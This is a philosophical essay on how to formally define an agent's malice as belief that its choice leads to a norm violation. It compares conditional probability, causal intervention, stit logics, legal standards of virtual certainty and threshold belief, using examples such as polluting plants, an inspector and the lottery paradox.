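The rule also doesn't help an outsider who judges the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies a proof-based procedure to a program that always plays "Low", when "High" would lead to the best outcome. The procedure can prove that the program does not play "Medium", and therefore that if the program plays "Medium", the best outcome follows, so it may recommend "Medium". An investigator who knows what an operator did could likewise prove anything about the actions the operator didn't take.

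Reasoning by implication does capture consequences of a choice that the choice does not physically cause. Suppose two plants on one river run the same program, and the river can absorb the waste of one plant but not both. The program can prove that if it discharges its waste, so does its copy, and the river gets dirty. Benson-Tilsen uses implications for a similar reason, because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Recognising copies matters if the same AI system runs many plants. But a definition of malice also needs the agent's beliefs about options it rejects, and the material conditional is useless for describing those beliefs.

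### Conditional probability

Conditional probability avoids the trivial beliefs by ignoring situations where the agent does something else. Pr(V | a) is Pr(V and a) divided by Pr(a). For the plant operator, Pr(V | store) is 0.01 whether it gives storage a probability of 0.03 or 0.9. But if it gives storage a probability of 0, the calculation is 0/0, which is undefined, so the operator has no belief about whether storage would lead to a violation. This is better than believing everything, but a determined polluter still has no belief that it could have kept the river clean.

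If the agent has a little doubt about which action it will take, the probability is defined but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that would depart from its usual action only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, as do Soares and Fallenstein. Similarly, a plant controller that always dumps its waste might know that it would store the waste only because of a hardware fault. A faulty controller would probably open the wrong valves as well, so Pr(V | store) may be close to 1 even though storage is safe. The controller then mistakes an effect of the fault for an effect of storage.

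One remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at times it can't predict, so that its probabilities come from experience. A plant would then have to pollute the river now and then to learn what pollution does. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an unexpected act can have different effects from a habitual one. A security guard who steals on a random impulse may get away with it, but an interviewer who can read character would never hire one who steals as a matter of policy.

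### An inspector who visits failing plants

The larger problem with conditional probability is that an action can be a sign of a violation without contributing to it. Suppose half of all plants are failing, and an agency sends an inspector to every failing plant and no others. A failing plant pollutes the river with probability 1 if nobody inspects it and 0.98 if the inspector comes, because she occasionally finds the fault in time. Sound plants never pollute.

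The inspector visits every failing plant and no sound ones, so Pr(V | inspection) is 0.98 and Pr(V | no inspection) is 0. If belief means a probability of at least 0.95, an inspector who knows how the agency works believes that inspecting a plant leads to pollution. She therefore counts as malicious whenever she chooses to inspect one, even though only her visits ever prevent pollution.

To calculate the effect of a visit, one needs a causal model. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes the world with variables and equations, in which each equation shows how one variable depends on others. The inspector's world needs four variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

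- F: the plant is failing, with probability 0.5.
- W: a visit would find the fault in time, with probability 0.02.
- I: the inspector visits. The agency's rule is I = F.
- V: the river gets dirty. V = 1 if F = 1, unless both I and W are 1.

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting I to 1 removes the agency's rule, as if somebody had picked a plant at random and sent the inspector there. The plant is then failing with probability 0.5, and the visit does not help with probability 0.98, so the probability of pollution is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. Setting I to 0 gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On this reading the inspector is innocent, because 0.49 is well below any plausible threshold and her visit makes pollution slightly less likely.

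*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) applies the same method to an agent's own choices. A causal setting consists of equations and the values of all outside factors. The formula [A=a]V is true in a causal setting if V would hold there if the action variable A were set to a. An agent may be unsure about the equations, the outside factors or both, so Pr([A=a]V) is the total probability the agent gives to the settings in which the formula is true. The paper measures blameworthiness by comparing the probabilities the agent held before acting across the different actions.

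### Conditioning on why the inspector was sent

Someone who prefers conditional probability can reply that the inspector should also condition on the plant failing, which she knows from her orders by the time she decides whether to go. Pr(V | inspection, failing) is 0.98 and Pr(V | no inspection, failing) is 1, so her visit is the better choice after all. But the second figure is defined only if there is some chance that she will stay at home despite her orders; if she is certain to go, it is 0/0 again.

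Intervention gives the same two figures once she knows that the plant is failing:

| Reading | Plant unknown: she goes | Plant unknown: she stays | Known to be failing: she goes | Known to be failing: she stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Conditional probability | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 1, if she might stay |
| Intervention | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Known guarantee (stit) | No | No | No | Yes |

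Information about why the inspector was sent corrects the comparison between her options, so the reply works, but it does not fully clear her. A probability of 0.98 is still above the threshold of 0.95, so she counts as malicious under a definition that considers only the chosen action, whether it uses conditional probability or intervention.

The reply is a version of the "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by how probable each outcome is given that action. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The two conflict in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right nine times out of ten, evidential decision theory favours taking only the closed box,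 which has an expected value of $900,000 compared with $101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the closed box and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, because any common cause of the choice and the prediction must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that already knows its beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice, just as the inspector learns nothing more about the plant by going there.

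It isn't obvious that an agent can reach this state by thinking. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent gradually becomes more confident of choosing whichever option looks better. He found that the agent can get stuck when it is almost, but not completely, certain that it will take one box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the agent has no reason to stop there, since its choice still carries evidence that it hasn't taken into account. In his model, the agent keeps examining its own attitudes until the correlation disappears, and then becomes certain to take both boxes. He doesn't think this works for every agent, because conflicts remain for one that "expects not to be fully effective as an agent".

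Agents that cannot observe their own reasons are a harder case. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes agents that can use their goals to calculate what to do but can learn what those goals are only by watching their own actions. It calls this a bad design but not an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems. Such an agent can't condition on why it is acting, so its actions may still look like evidence for violations that they do not cause.

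Soares and Fallenstein argue, using the following case, that Eells's defence does not apply even to an agent that fully understands its situation. A wealthy AI agent assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher sends a message demanding $100 million in exactly two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this. Once the agent has received it, refusing means that there is a scandal and paying means that there isn't, so evidential reasoning tells the agent to pay, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

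Now suppose the scandal is about bribery, and let V mean that the company has paid bribes. Then Pr(V | refusal, message) is 1, so on the evidential reading, an agent that refuses to pay a blackmailer is malicious because of bribes that somebody else paid earlier. Under intervention, V has the same probability whether the agent pays the blackmailer or refuses. This seems to answer the evidential reply even if we accept that reply's assumptions, since the agent already knows exactly why it received the message.

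### What intervention leaves out

Defining malice with interventions has another advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal decision theory does not need to assign probabilities to the agent's own acts. An operator that is certain to dump its waste can therefore still have a sensible belief about what storing it would do. Some philosophers go further and deny that a deliberating agent has any probabilities for its own options, which would mean that Pr(V | a) does not exist at the moment of choice. Others hold that an agent may predict its own acts like any other event.

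An approach closely related to intervention uses the counterfactual conditional "if the agent did a, V would happen". The Alignment Forum's *Causal Decision Theory* cites a proof by David Lewis that no conditional can be defined whose probability always equals Pr(V | a), so the dispute can't be settled by defining one.

Intervention works badly for the two plants that run the same program. Suppose the program has not yet decided and assigns probability 0.5 to its copy discharging waste. Setting its own action to "discharge" does not change the copy's action, so Pr([A=discharge]V) is 0.5. But the copies always act alike, so Pr(V | discharge) is 1. A program that knows this and discharges its waste seems as malicious as one that pollutes the river on its own. The two count as equally malicious under the causal reading only if we use the program's probabilities after it has decided, when it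 can work out what its copy will do.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes the best current case for treating such correlations as a proper basis for choice. Its agents predict their own actions together with the rest of the world, so each choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Similar agents are not rare, since several AI systems may be instances of the same base model. The paper also proves that an agent which starts by favouring simpler universes will always treat its own behaviour as informative about its environment, because a universe with similar agents takes less code to describe. That is a good reason to use conditional probability for copies, but it doesn't apply to the inspector or the victim of blackmail.

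Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also thinks that neither theory gets every case right. He holds that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, while examples by the philosopher Arif Ahmed support evidential decision theory. He proposes to judge an option by how likely a good outcome is if the agent takes that option and all the facts that the decision does not causally affect are as they actually are.

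A causal reading also depends on the model. Halpern accepts that one event can cause another in one model but not in a closely related one, and he considers this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model describes the world better. A definition based on belief has to use the agent's own model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, however, do not always use the agent's own probabilities. If a driver who has had several beers honestly thinks a crash is unlikely, or a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings, they would use the probabilities that the person should have had. This is reasonable for blame, but it would turn the belief definition of malice into a definition of negligence.

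### When the choice must guarantee the violation

The stit reading classifies the inspector correctly without comparing probabilities. If she visits a failing plant, she doesn't guarantee a violation, because she may find the fault in time. If she knows that the plant is failing and stays at home, she knowingly guarantees a violation that she could have helped to prevent, which makes her malicious under the formula Kₐ[a xstit]V ∧ ¬Kₐ□XV.

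This reading also avoids the problems with unchosen actions. Every available choice lies on at least one history, so a choice doesn't guarantee a violation merely because the agent is certain not to make it. The agent that refuses to pay the blackmailer is also innocent. It can infer from its refusal that the company has paid bribes, but it knows that this was settled before it chose.

But on the stit reading, a tiny chance of a clean river excuses the inspector, just as it excuses the operator that discharges waste through the channel. If an uninspected failing plant polluted with probability 0.999 instead of 1, an inspector who knew that the plant was failing and stayed at home would be innocent. Under intervention, her probability of a violation would only fall from 1 to 0.999.

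## How certain must the agent be?

A plant operator discharges waste through the channel, 98% sure that this will pollute the river. Whether the operator is malicious depends on whether Bᵢ[a]V requires knowledge, certain belief or only near certainty (a probability of at least t). Knowledge implies certainty, and certainty meets every threshold, so a definition that requires a weaker attitude counts more agents as malicious.

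### Agents who are wrong

Suppose a woman stirs sugar into her husband's tea, certain that it is arsenic. Like the operator that mistook clean water for toxic waste, she is malicious if the schema requires belief with certainty, but not if it requires knowledge.

Under England's Criminal Attempts Act, as Ashton explains, someone who plants a fake bomb sold to him by undercover police can still be guilty of an attempt because he believed it was real. The *Model Penal Code* similarly denies a defence of mistake to anyone who would have been guilty of another offence "had the situation been as he supposed".

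Believing that one is breaking the law is not enough, though. Ashton describes the case of Taaffe, who was enlisted to import cannabis resin from Holland. Taaffe thought that he was carrying currency and that importing currency was a crime. Importing currency was legal, and he was not guilty. The belief definition gives the same result if V stands for breaching a particular existing norm, because Taaffe did not believe that he was breaking the ban on cannabis, and there was no ban on currency.

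In the opposite case, an agent causes harm without a guilty belief. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) describes an anaesthetist whose patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient's stomach has been empty for at least eight hours. He ate a full meal one hour before he arrived, but his chart is wrong about this. The anaesthetist trusts the chart, gives the anaesthetic and kills him. In the paper's logic, she sees to it that he dies, but she neither knows nor believes that she is doing so. She therefore isn't malicious under any of the three standards.

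Under a knowledge definition, whether the woman is malicious depends on what the shopkeeper sold her. If he had sold her arsenic, she would have known that she was poisoning her husband, though her own thinking would have been the same. Broersen (2014), in *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, examines this kind of luck. A man drinks ten beers and drives home carefully. In one version, the police stop him after a kilometre and fine him 300 euros. In the other, he fatally hits someone at the same point, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter. Broersen argues that the two drivers are morally alike, because they made the same choice and took the same risk, and that only the law has reasons to treat them differently. If he is right, a definition of malice meant to describe the agent's mind should use belief. Knowledge is better suited to deciding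 who should be held responsible for a harm that has occurred.

### Full belief as probability 1

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen keep the knowledge operator of Broersen's earlier logic and add, over the same situations, a probability function μ for each agent. An agent fully believes φ if the situations where φ is true have probability 1, given the agent's information. The conditional form is:

B^ψ φ is true if and only if μ(φ | ψ and the agent's information) = 1

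The formula means that after learning ψ, the agent believes that φ was the case.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* includes a calculation for the anaesthetist's decision. Before taking account of the chart, she assigns a probability of 0.9 to an empty stomach and 0.1 to a full one. A successful anaesthetic has a value of 1, the patient's death has a value of −1, and withholding the anaesthetic has a value of 0. Giving it has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so by her own beliefs she ought to give it. She couldn't work out what to do from knowledge alone, because giving the anaesthetic is better if the patient's stomach is empty and worse if it is full, and she doesn't know which.

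The model represents the chart through the anaesthetist's conditional beliefs. If she learns that the patient has not eaten, she becomes certain that his stomach is empty. If she learns that he has eaten, she becomes certain that the anaesthetic will kill him. An anaesthetist who learned that the patient had eaten and gave the anaesthetic anyway would be malicious.

Now suppose that she has read the chart and gives a probability of 0 to his having eaten, when a nurse tells her about the meal. The usual definition of conditional probability gives 0/0 here, as it did for the operator that was certain not to store its waste. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen avoid this by taking conditional probability as primitive, meaning that they do not define it as a ratio of other probabilities. The function μ(A | B) has a value for every pair of sets of situations and obeys a multiplication rule:

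μ(A and B | C) = μ(A | B and C) × μ(B | C)

Let B be the meal, C the anaesthetist's information after reading the chart, and A the patient's death. If μ(B | C) is 0, both sides of the equation are 0 whatever the value of μ(A | B and C). The rule therefore doesn't determine that value, so the modeller can set it to 1. The anaesthetist can then be certain that there was no meal and still hold the sensible belief that the anaesthetic would kill the patient if there had been one.

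The rules also allow μ to equal 1 for every A once she has learned something, in which case she would believe both that the patient will die and that he won't. The paper's logic excludes this with a separate axiom, under which learning something true never leads an agent to believe a contradiction. Other ways to handle surprises include giving them infinitely small probabilities and ranking several probability functions in order of importance. The paper concedes that its example makes little use of its own method, since the probability for a meal is 0.1 and ordinary division would have worked.

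Primitive conditional probability also lets a determined polluter have beliefs about options it is certain to reject. It does not solve the problem of the inspector who visits failing plants, whose visits are evidence of pollution but do not cause it.

### Probability 1 and truth in every situation

In this logic, an agent fully believes whatever it knows. But it can fully believe something without knowing it, because it may assign probability 0 to a situation it cannot rule out. The woman with the sugar cannot tell her situation from one in which the powder is arsenic, and she assigns probability 1 to the powder being arsenic, although it is actually sugar.

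A belief with probability 1 can also be true without being knowledge. If the shopkeeper had sold her arsenic but she couldn't tell it from sugar, she would have been right and certain, but still unable to rule out a situation in which the powder was harmless. Infinite models contain further cases, such as a fair coin tossed forever, which will land heads at some point with probability 1 even though an endless sequence of tails is possible.

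Knowledge also differs from certain belief in that an agent in this logic keeps believing what it knows, whatever else it learns. But it can give up a belief it holds with probability 1, as the anaesthetist does when the nurse tells her about the meal.

The mistaken poisoner is certain that the powder is arsenic, but she doesn't know it. In this logic, an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't, and is therefore certain that it doesn't. So the poisoner is certain both that the powder is arsenic and that she doesn't know it is, an awkward combination that the paper does not discuss. This suggests that the operator K stands for something narrower than everyday knowledge, namely what the agent's information rules out. People who say that a poisoner "knew what she was doing" probably mean something closer to justified certainty.

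### Calculating the chance of a violation

Broersen had already added probabilities to stit logic in 2011 to represent actions that can fail. His simplest example is someone who tries to open a door while another person unexpectedly holds it shut from the other side. The new operator [ag xstit≥c]φ means that agent ag makes a choice it believes has a chance of at least c of bringing about φ.

The agent assigns probabilities to the choices that every other agent is making at the same moment. "Nature" can be one of these agents, so the method also covers accidents. For each outcome that the agent's choice leaves open, the chance-of-success function, CoS, multiplies the probabilities of the other agents' choices that lead to it. It then adds up these products for the outcomes where φ is true. The formula [ag xstit≥c]φ is true if CoS is at least c.

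At the plant, the second operator leaves the filter off with probability 0.98, and nature makes the storage tank leak with probability 0.01. This gives four combinations:

| Filter | Storage tank | Probability | Dump | Discharge through the channel | Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Holds | 0.9702 | Violation | Violation | Clean |
| Off | Leaks | 0.0098 | Violation | Violation | Violation |
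| On | Holds | 0.0198 | Violation | Clean | Clean |
| On | Leaks | 0.0002 | Violation | Clean | Violation |
| **CoS for V** | | | **1** | **0.98** | **0.01** |

If the plant operator uses the channel, [ag xstit≥0.98]V is true and [ag xstit≥0.99]V is false. The first formula stays true even if the filter is running and the river stays clean, because it describes what the operator believed about the choice.

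The probabilities of the filter and the leak are the same whichever option the operator takes, so the calculation resembles the intervention reading of "if". An agent also gives probability 1 to whatever it is choosing, so its own options never lead to a division by zero. But the model requires other agents' choices to be independent of the agent's own and of one another, so it can't represent two plants that run the same program and know that they do.

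A more serious limitation is that the probabilities cover only what others are choosing, not the state that the agent is in. The train passenger with the deadly disease guarantees an infection by sitting down, so his CoS for infection is 1. According to the formula, he believes that he has a 100% chance of infecting his neighbour, when he has no idea that he will. To get a belief definition of malice from this operator, we have to add uncertainty about the state, most simply by averaging CoS over the states that the agent thinks possible. If an unlabelled tank is equally likely to hold waste or clean water, discharging it through the channel has a 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 chance of breaking the permit.

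### Who escapes if the definition requires certainty?

Broersen requires every choice available to another agent to have a probability above zero. An agent may think it very unlikely that somebody will intervene, but if that person is able to, the agent cannot dismiss the possibility. This has a simple mathematical effect:

1. Every combination of the other agents' choices has a probability above zero, and these probabilities add up to 1.
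2. If V fails to follow in even one combination, that combination's probability is missing from the sum, so CoS is below 1.
3. CoS is therefore 1 only if V follows whatever the others do, which is what it means for the choice to guarantee V.

Broersen states that [ag xstit]φ and [ag xstit≥1]φ are equivalent. In *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, Streit reports a similar correspondence for definitions of responsibility in another probabilistic stit logic.

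The following consequences for malice are derived from Broersen's model, though he does not state them himself. If malice requires a chance of 1 that the harm occurs, an agent is not malicious when another agent might still prevent the harm. The operator that uses the channel is therefore not malicious, as on the stit reading. Neither is a man who pushes a stranger in front of a train, if a bystander might pull her back. Since nature counts as an agent, a killer is not malicious if his gun might have jammed.

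An agent could also create the excuse easily. An operator that wants to dump its waste could fit the outfall with a valve that closes at random once in a million discharges. The chance of a violation would then be 0.999999, and the operator would no longer count as malicious, although it had done almost nothing to protect the river.

The logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen doesn't have this constraint, so an operator can be certain that the filter will be off. But dropping the constraint makes guilt depend on overconfidence. If two bombers have identical bombs, a novice who thinks bombs never fail would be malicious, while an expert who knows that one in ten thousand fails would be innocent.

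Broersen's 2014 chapter contains an example of how much a requirement of certainty can exclude. He first writes the legal prohibition on taking a risk of at least k of some harm D as:

□([ag xstit≥k]D → [ag xstit≥1](D → V))

Under this rule, an agent that takes the risk commits a violation if the harm occurs. He then simplifies the rule to □([ag xstit≥1]D → [ag xstit≥1]V), which he says is equivalent. But the simplified rule applies only to agents whose choice guarantees the harm, so the two are not equivalent. The drunk driver in his example has a 0.1 chance of hitting someone, so under the simplified rule the driver does not commit a violation even if he kills a pedestrian.

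### "Practically certain" and "virtually certain"

Criminal law has settled on a standard just below certainty. The *Model Penal Code* uses the phrase "practically certain", and its English counterpart is "virtual certainty", which the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not allege that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they did. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter because the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

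Lord Steyn's speech in the case shows how hard it had been to find a workable standard. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman burnt down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but each applied a different test. One required that death or serious harm be highly probable, another that it be probable, and the third that there be a serious risk of it. In *Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords narrowed the test to a probability "little short of overwhelming". The Court of Appeal introduced the direction on virtual certainty a year later in *Nedrick*, and Lord Steyn noted that it had apparently caused no practical difficulties in the twelve years since.

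Under the direction Ashton quotes, a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty "barring some unforeseen intervention" and the defendant appreciated this. The defendant's belief must therefore be true. A defendant who wrongly thinks his act is virtually certain to kill does not meet the standard, though he may still be guilty of an attempt.

The words "barring some unforeseen intervention" seem intended to address the problem derived above, but there are two ways to reconstruct their formal meaning. On one reading, virtual certainty is a high probability, and the threshold t leaves room for a small chance of rescue. On the other, it is certainty given N, the condition that nothing unforeseen intervenes, which the conditional belief operator could express as B^N[a]V.

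The conditional and threshold readings differ when the agent foresees an unlikely rescue. Suppose an operator has fitted a valve that has a one-in-a-million chance of closing and preventing a violation. The operator foresees that the valve may close, so it is not certain of a violation even given N. It therefore does not meet the definition on the conditional reading, but it does on the threshold reading unless t is above 0.999999. The threshold reading is better for defining malice, but it again requires a number, and neither the *Model Penal Code* nor the *Woollin* direction provides one.

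Lord Steyn accepted that requiring virtual certainty lets some dangerous people escape a murder conviction. His example was a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, a death the terrorist may not have foreseen as virtually certain. Lord Steyn thought this tolerable because the terrorist could still be guilty of manslaughter and receive a life sentence. A definition that sorts agents only into malicious and not malicious has no equivalent of manslaughter for such cases.

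### Oblique intent for algorithms

In English law, a person has oblique intent if they do not aim at a result but foresee it as a virtually certain side effect of pursuing something else. Ashton adapted the idea to algorithms because he expects them to cause criminal harm more often as a side effect than as a goal. In his definition, an agent obliquely intends a result X if it intends another result Y and estimates that X is almost certain to follow from the action, or from the action together with Y.

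Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, replaces "almost certain" with a confidence level C between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends X through action a if at least one of these is true:

- Pr([a]X) > C
- Pr([a](X and Y)) / Pr([a]Y) > C

The first condition is threshold belief, calculated by intervention. The second is calculated using only the cases in which the agent gets what it wants. Ashton illustrates the second condition with the man who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance, this time using a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The probability that the passengers die is 0.015, far below any plausible C. But if the bomber collects the insurance, the bomb must have exploded, so the passengers are certainly dead. The probability under the second condition is therefore 0.015 / 0.015 = 1, and he obliquely intends their deaths.

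This follows a proposal by the Law Commission and avoids the injustice of excusing the bomber because he bought a cheap bomb. The operator that uses the channel saves the same money whether or not the river gets dirty, so its chance of a violation is 0.98 under both conditions.

To apply the first condition, a court needs to know only that the agent was pursuing something else. The second also requires it to know what that was, which is the kind of question a definition based on belief was meant to avoid. Someone who wants a pure belief definition therefore has to accept that the man with the unreliable bomb is not malicious, or find another reason to condemn him.

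### Is it better to require certainty?

The logical argument for requiring certainty is strong, because if two results each have a chance of 1, so does their combination. At lower levels, the combination may be less likely than either result alone. In Broersen's 2014 system, if two results have chances of at least c and k, their combination is guaranteed only a chance of at least c + k − 1. Two violations at 0.98 each may therefore have a joint chance of only 0.96, and with enough violations the guaranteed chance falls to zero, which is the source of the lottery paradox. Broersen's axioms are also known to be complete when c is 1, meaning that they can prove every valid formula. For the full probabilistic system, he reports only that they never prove an invalid one.

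Requiring certainty also avoids an arbitrary probability threshold. A rule that makes an operator malicious at 0.95 and innocent at 0.949 is hard to justify. The judges in *Hyam* could not agree even on a verbal standard. In discussing recklessness, Ashton points out that a single level of acceptable risk makes little sense, because a 0.5% chance of killing someone is much worse than a 0.5% chance of breaking a window.

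The objection to requiring certainty is that realistic agents are almost never certain what their actions will do. Broersen introduced probabilities because he found it "highly unrealistic" to assume that actions can never fail. A program that estimates its chances from data will seldom have grounds to assign a probability of exactly 1 to any outcome of its actions. Under a definition that requires certainty, such a program would almost never count as malicious.

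A defender of certainty can reply that every model leaves things out, and that the killer's chance of success is 1 again if we ignore the possibility that the gun jams. But this moves the probability threshold into the choice of model, where it is harder to see and dispute. Somebody still has to decide which possibilities are remote enough to ignore, and a one-in-a-million jam will seem easier to leave out than a filter that runs one day in fifty.

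Broersen's moral prohibitions suggest a better way to keep certainty, which is to put the number into the norm. Let D mean that the river gets dirty. A rule against taking a 5% risk of this can be written as:

□([ag xstit≥0.05]D → [ag xstit≥1]V)

An operator that uses the channel takes a risk of 0.98, so it is certain to violate this rule, even if the river stays clean. An operator that stores its waste takes a risk of 0.01, which does not violate the rule. A definition of malice can therefore require certainty without excluding the operator that uses the channel. The lawmaker can also set a lower limit on the risk of killing people than on the risk of breaking windows.

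This works only for rules that forbid taking risks. Many of the most important norms forbid causing a result, such as someone's death, and an agent that is uncertain about the result is still uncertain about V. The risk rule also depends on the agent's own estimate, so an operator that honestly but foolishly put the chance of pollution at 4% would not break it. For norms about results, a belief definition that applies to realistic agents has to accept a probability below 1.

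## Which rules of reasoning fail when certainty becomes high probability?

If a definition of malice counts beliefs held with probability below 1, some familiar rules of reasoning fail. An agent can believe A and believe B without believing "A and B". Whether an agent is malicious can then depend on how we describe its victims or count its actions.

### The Lockean thesis

The philosopher Richard Foley gave the name "Lockean thesis" to the idea that it is rational to believe a proposition if its probability is high enough. As *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* notes, people often credit the idea to John Locke. This is threshold belief, which Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, use to define an agent's whole set of beliefs:

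Bφ if and only if Pr(φ) ≥ t

The threshold has to be above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, an agent could believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will not.

A bet gives the number t a practical meaning. Van Eijck and Renne (2014) point out in *Belief as Willingness to Bet* that an agent whose probability for φ is above 0.95 expects to gain by staking $95 to receive $100 if φ is true. The plant operator that discharges waste through the channel assigns a probability of 0.98 to a violation, so it would expect to gain 0.98 × $100 − $95 = $3 by betting that it is about to break its permit.

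### Which rules survive?

*Probabilistic Multi-agent Only-believing* (Feng and Lakemeyer, 2024) proves that belief with probability 1 obeys KD45, the standard logic of idealised belief. Agents in this logic believe whatever follows from their beliefs, never believe a contradiction, and are right about what they do and do not believe. Threshold belief keeps only some of these properties. The table applies when there are finitely many possible situations.

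| Rule | Certain belief | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that believes A does not also believe "not A" | Holds | Holds if t is above 1/2 |
| An agent that believes A believes whatever follows from A alone | Holds | Holds |
| An agent that believes A and believes B believes "A and B" | Holds | Fails |
| An agent believes whatever follows from several of its beliefs together | Holds | Fails |
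| All of an agent's beliefs could be true at once | Holds | Fails |
| An agent knows what it believes and what it does not believe | Holds | Holds |
| Learning something it considered possible never destroys an agent's belief | Holds | Fails |

The second rule still holds because anything that follows from A is true wherever A is true, so it is at least as probable as A. Flaminio and colleagues observe that if an agent's threshold beliefs were also closed under conjunction, they would be closed under all logical deduction.

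Introspection still holds in van Eijck and Renne's models because an agent assigns the same probabilities in all the situations it cannot tell apart. Under a threshold definition, an agent that believes its action will lead to a violation therefore always knows that it believes this, so no agent is malicious without realising it. This is an idealisation, as is the assumption that agents have exact probabilities. *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty* (2024) points out that someone who puts the chance of rain at "at least 50%" usually has no definite figure in mind. Feng and Lakemeyer give each agent a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, because they find it counterintuitive that an agent should always know its exact degree of belief.

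### Believing two things but not both

Let t be 0.95, and suppose that a site operator is about to start a machine. It gives a probability of 0.96 to breaking its waste permit and 0.96 to breaking a noise limit, and the two are independent. The probability that it breaks both is:

0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216

The operator believes it will violate the permit and believes it will violate the noise limit, but does not believe it will violate both. If a law imposes a heavier penalty for violating both at once, the operator is malicious under each separate rule but not under that law.

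If the violations are not independent, the joint probability may be lower still. Broersen's lower bound for two results extends to any number of beliefs:

1. Each belief has a probability of at least t, so it is false with probability at most 1 − t.
2. The probability that at least one of n beliefs is false is at most the sum of these, n(1 − t).
3. The probability that all n beliefs are true is therefore at least 1 − n(1 − t).

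If an agent has ten beliefs, each with probability 0.95, the probability that they are all true is at least 0.50. For twenty such beliefs the lower bound is 0, so an agent can have twenty beliefs that cannot all be true. If the beliefs are independent, the probability that they are all true is above the bound, but for fourteen beliefs it is still only 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49.

The same problem affects arguments with several steps. Suppose the operator assigns a probability of 0.96 to both "the waste will reach the river" and "if the waste reaches the river, it will exceed the permitted limit". The conclusion that the waste will exceed the limit may have a probability of only 0.92. The operator can thus accept every step of an argument that it will break the permit and still not count as malicious. Van Eijck and Renne prove that no threshold below 1 prevents such failures.

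One response is to allow conjunctions only under certain conditions. *When adjunction fails* (Teng, 2012) looks for cases in which the overall chance of error can be limited, so that a restricted form of the rule holds. The lower bound above suggests a simple version. To guarantee a conjunction of n beliefs at level t, each belief needs a probability of at least 1 − (1 − t)/n. With t = 0.95, two beliefs would need 0.975 each, and ten would need 0.995. But then whether the operator believed that it would break the permit would depend on how many other beliefs somebody wanted to combine with this one.

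### A device that kills one person in a hundred

Suppose somebody switches on a device that will kill exactly one of 100 people, chosen at random. Each has a 0.99 chance of surviving, which is above the threshold of 0.95. The killer therefore believes that Ann will survive, that Bob will survive, and so on for all 100 people. But the killer is also certain that one of them will die, so these 101 beliefs cannot all be true.

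This is a version of the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961 using a lottery with one winning ticket. Raising the threshold doesn't solve it, because a larger lottery produces the same paradox. For a threshold of 1 − ε, *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) uses a lottery with 1/ε tickets, rounded up. A device that kills one person in 20 is therefore enough when t is 0.95, and one that kills one person in 10,000 is enough when t is 0.9999.

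Whether the killer is malicious depends on what V stands for. If V means "someone has been killed", its probability is 1 and the killer is malicious under any version of the belief definition. If there is a separate norm for each person, so that V means "Ann has been killed", its probability is 0.01. The killer then isn't malicious with respect to Ann or anyone else.

Requiring certain belief doesn't change these two verdicts. But if belief requires probability 1, the killer has no belief about whether Ann will survive, whereas under the Lockean thesis the killer can truthfully say of each person, "I believed that this one would be safe." If such a belief counts as an excuse, the killer has an excuse for each of the 100 people, even though the 100 beliefs can't all be true.

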